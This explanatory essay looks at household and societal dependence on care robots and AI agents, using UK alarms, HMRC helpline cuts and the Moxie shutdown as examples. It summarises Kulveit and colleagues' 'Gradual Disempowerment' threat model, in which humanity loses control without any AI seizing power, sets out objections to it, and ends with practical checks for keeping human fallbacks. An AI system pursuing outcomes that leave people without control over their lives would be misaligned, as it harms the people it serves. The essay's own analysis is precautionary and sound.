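When the robot arrives, the daughter visits twice a week, a carer comes on weekday mornings and a neighbour has a key. Switching the robot off would mean a little extra work for them. After three safe years, the daughter has taken a job with weekend shifts, the council has ended the morning visits and the neighbour has moved away. If replacing the robot now takes ten hours of paid care a week at £25 an hour, switching it off costs £13,000 a year, and finding a carer may take weeks. The family might have stopped using the robot after one worrying incident in the first year, but by the fourth they have a strong reason to explain the same incident away.

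Britain's personal alarms show how hard it can be to replace a service people depend on. About 1.8 million people have one, often a pendant that calls for help over the telephone line. Phone companies have been replacing analogue lines with digital ones, and some alarms failed after the change. In December 2023 the companies agreed to pause compulsory switches, and the industry later moved its deadline from the end of 2025 to January 2027. The alarms had let many people live alone with less supervision, so even a planned change could leave someone unable to call for help after a fall.

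Public services can also remove the human alternative too early. The National Audit Office reported in 2024 that HMRC, the British tax authority, had cut customer service staff because it expected online services to reduce calls. Calls did not fall as much as planned, and in 2022–23 callers spent a combined 798 years on hold. In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for half of each year, then halted the plan a day later after protests. It could reverse the decision quickly because the helpline still had advisers. Robodebt was harsher because people who could not reach a helpful official also had to disprove a debt.

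As far as the evidence shows, care robots have not yet led to similar cuts. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese nursing home that tried three robots, including one for lifting residents. Staff soon stopped using the lifting robot because it was cumbersome, and the robots generally added to their work. Karen Eggleston and colleagues found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers, mainly on flexible contracts. These robots did much less than the household's general-purpose robot, so the studies don't show what would happen with a machine that replaced several hours of care a day. They are still a reason not to assume that every care robot will eliminate a building's care staff.

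The maker can also withdraw the machine. In December 2024 the company behind Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, ran out of money and warned owners that the robots would stop working because they relied on its servers. Parents had to explain this to children who had grown fond of the robots. The loss would be more urgent for an older person who relied on a robot to fetch her walking frame.

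### When dependence is worth having

Depending on a machine is not harmful in itself. A wheelchair user depends on her chair, and few people would suggest that she practise managing without it. Henry Evans, who lost almost all movement after a stroke, has used a mobile robot at home to scratch an itch and feed himself. He has lost no skill by delegating these tasks, because he could not do them alone.

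Many disabled people define independence as control over their own lives, including the help they receive. A woman who needs a carer to get a drink has to drink when the carer is there. With a robot she can choose the time, so delegating the movement gives her back a decision. The robot should be compared with the care she would actually receive without it, which may be a hurried 15-minute visit or nothing.

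Machines can also improve family life. If a robot has already cleaned the kitchen, a daughter can spend her visit talking to her mother. The family still decides whether she keeps visiting. A sensible arrangement keeps the benefit and ensures that someone would notice within a day if the machine stopped working.

### Small delegations and lost influence

The resident's agent now chooses her electricity supplier, her insurance and most of her groceries. She could reverse any of these choices, and each saves her time. But if ten million households use similar agents that compare only prices, a supplier that pays for a good telephone helpline will lose customers. The helpline may close even though none of those customers wanted it to.

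Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that changes like this could eventually leave humanity without control over its future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
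3. As AI does more of this work, firms and states need people less, so both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where firms or states already profit from harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, companies can use economic power to obtain laws that increase it.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

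Competition drives much of this dependence. A firm that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, whatever its managers would prefer. Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the work, which makes it more likely that AI will do so before it is ready. Kulveit and colleagues compare the political danger to that in states that live on oil money, where the government has less reason to listen to citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

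Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing the money could move the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on government payments at a time when the government depended less on them. Redistribution would make control of the government matter even more, though they don't claim it is useless.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow the process. People organise, strike, vote and refuse to buy things, and he thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. The banks' restrictions on agents and California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone are examples of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but doubt that it will last, because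 those who hold back may lose to rivals who do not. The events of 2026 support Jedlička's claim that people will react, but they are too recent to show whether the reaction can survive years of competition.

Another objection is that handing decisions to AI might be good. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI aligned with human interests could handle many problems better. It also asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. The first argument depends largely on whose interests the AI serves, since an agent that faithfully follows a company's instructions may still help it replace workers and lobby against protections for them. Waiting is also risky because the early stages could look like success, with cheap goods and efficient services, while people became less able to change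 course.

Retired people are a difficult case for the argument. They do little paid work, but in many democracies they have considerable political power because they vote, so influence does not always depend on labour. However, they also have the support of working relatives and of younger voters who expect to grow old. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived. Both examples suggest that institutions can protect people whose work a state does not need, but neither shows what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

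The early steps of the argument are much better supported than the last. Firms respond to competition, and people without alternatives have less bargaining power. But Kulveit and colleagues give no tested model showing that these pressures would lead to a permanent loss of control, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing one. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer precautions that would be useful even if no such loss occurred.

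### Four practical checks

A household can start by listing everything it has delegated, because people who hand over tasks one at a time rarely notice how many they have handed over in total. Four years after the robot arrived, the family's list might look like this.

| Work delegated | Who could take over | How soon | When they last did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Resident, using the dial | At once | Last winter |
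| Tablets | Pharmacist, with a weekly tray | The same day | Two months ago |
| Cleaning floors | Nobody needs to for a week | After a week | Last year |
| Fetching and carrying | A carer, if the agency has one | Two to three weeks | Never |
| Bills | Daughter, with her own access | The same day | Three years ago |
| Messages to friends | Resident | At once | Last week |

The list shows that the family needs a working alternative for fetching and carrying. An agency's phone number isn't enough if the agency has no carers free. Two hours of care every fortnight at £25 an hour would cost £1,300 a year, a tenth of the cost of replacing the robot entirely. At least one carer would then already know the resident and her home. The family should also ask which machines would stop together. The robot and the software agent may depend on the same broadband connection, while the thermostat does not.

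People then need to practise taking over. The daughter could pay the bills herself one month in every six, starting without notes from the agent. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* treats maintaining competence as part of training doctors to use AI. Practice alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unassisted results still fell. The daughter should therefore also check how well she did. If she misses a bill or needs an hour to find the account number, the family should fix that before giving the agent more authority.

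A company or public service can prepare for a sudden failure by keeping enough trained staff to handle it, switching the system off for a planned day as a test, and counting how many of its services rely on one supplier. If 50 offices each plan to borrow staff from the others, the plan won't work when a failure affects all 50. Keeping spare staff costs money every year, so services where people can't wait, such as emergency alarms and benefit payments, should come first.

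The remaining check is whether the people affected can still refuse to use the machine. British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015, so a customer who dislikes online banking may have no branch within reach, even with a right to visit one. A helpline that nobody answers gives people no real choice either. A public service can test this by having someone ask for a human and recording how long it takes to reach a person who can change the decision.

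At home, the resident should be able to refuse the robot without having to move into care. If the carer's visits have stopped and her daughter can't come, she may agree to the robot only because she has no other help. The family should ask her whether she wants it while the old arrangements still exist, and ask again before cancelling any of them.
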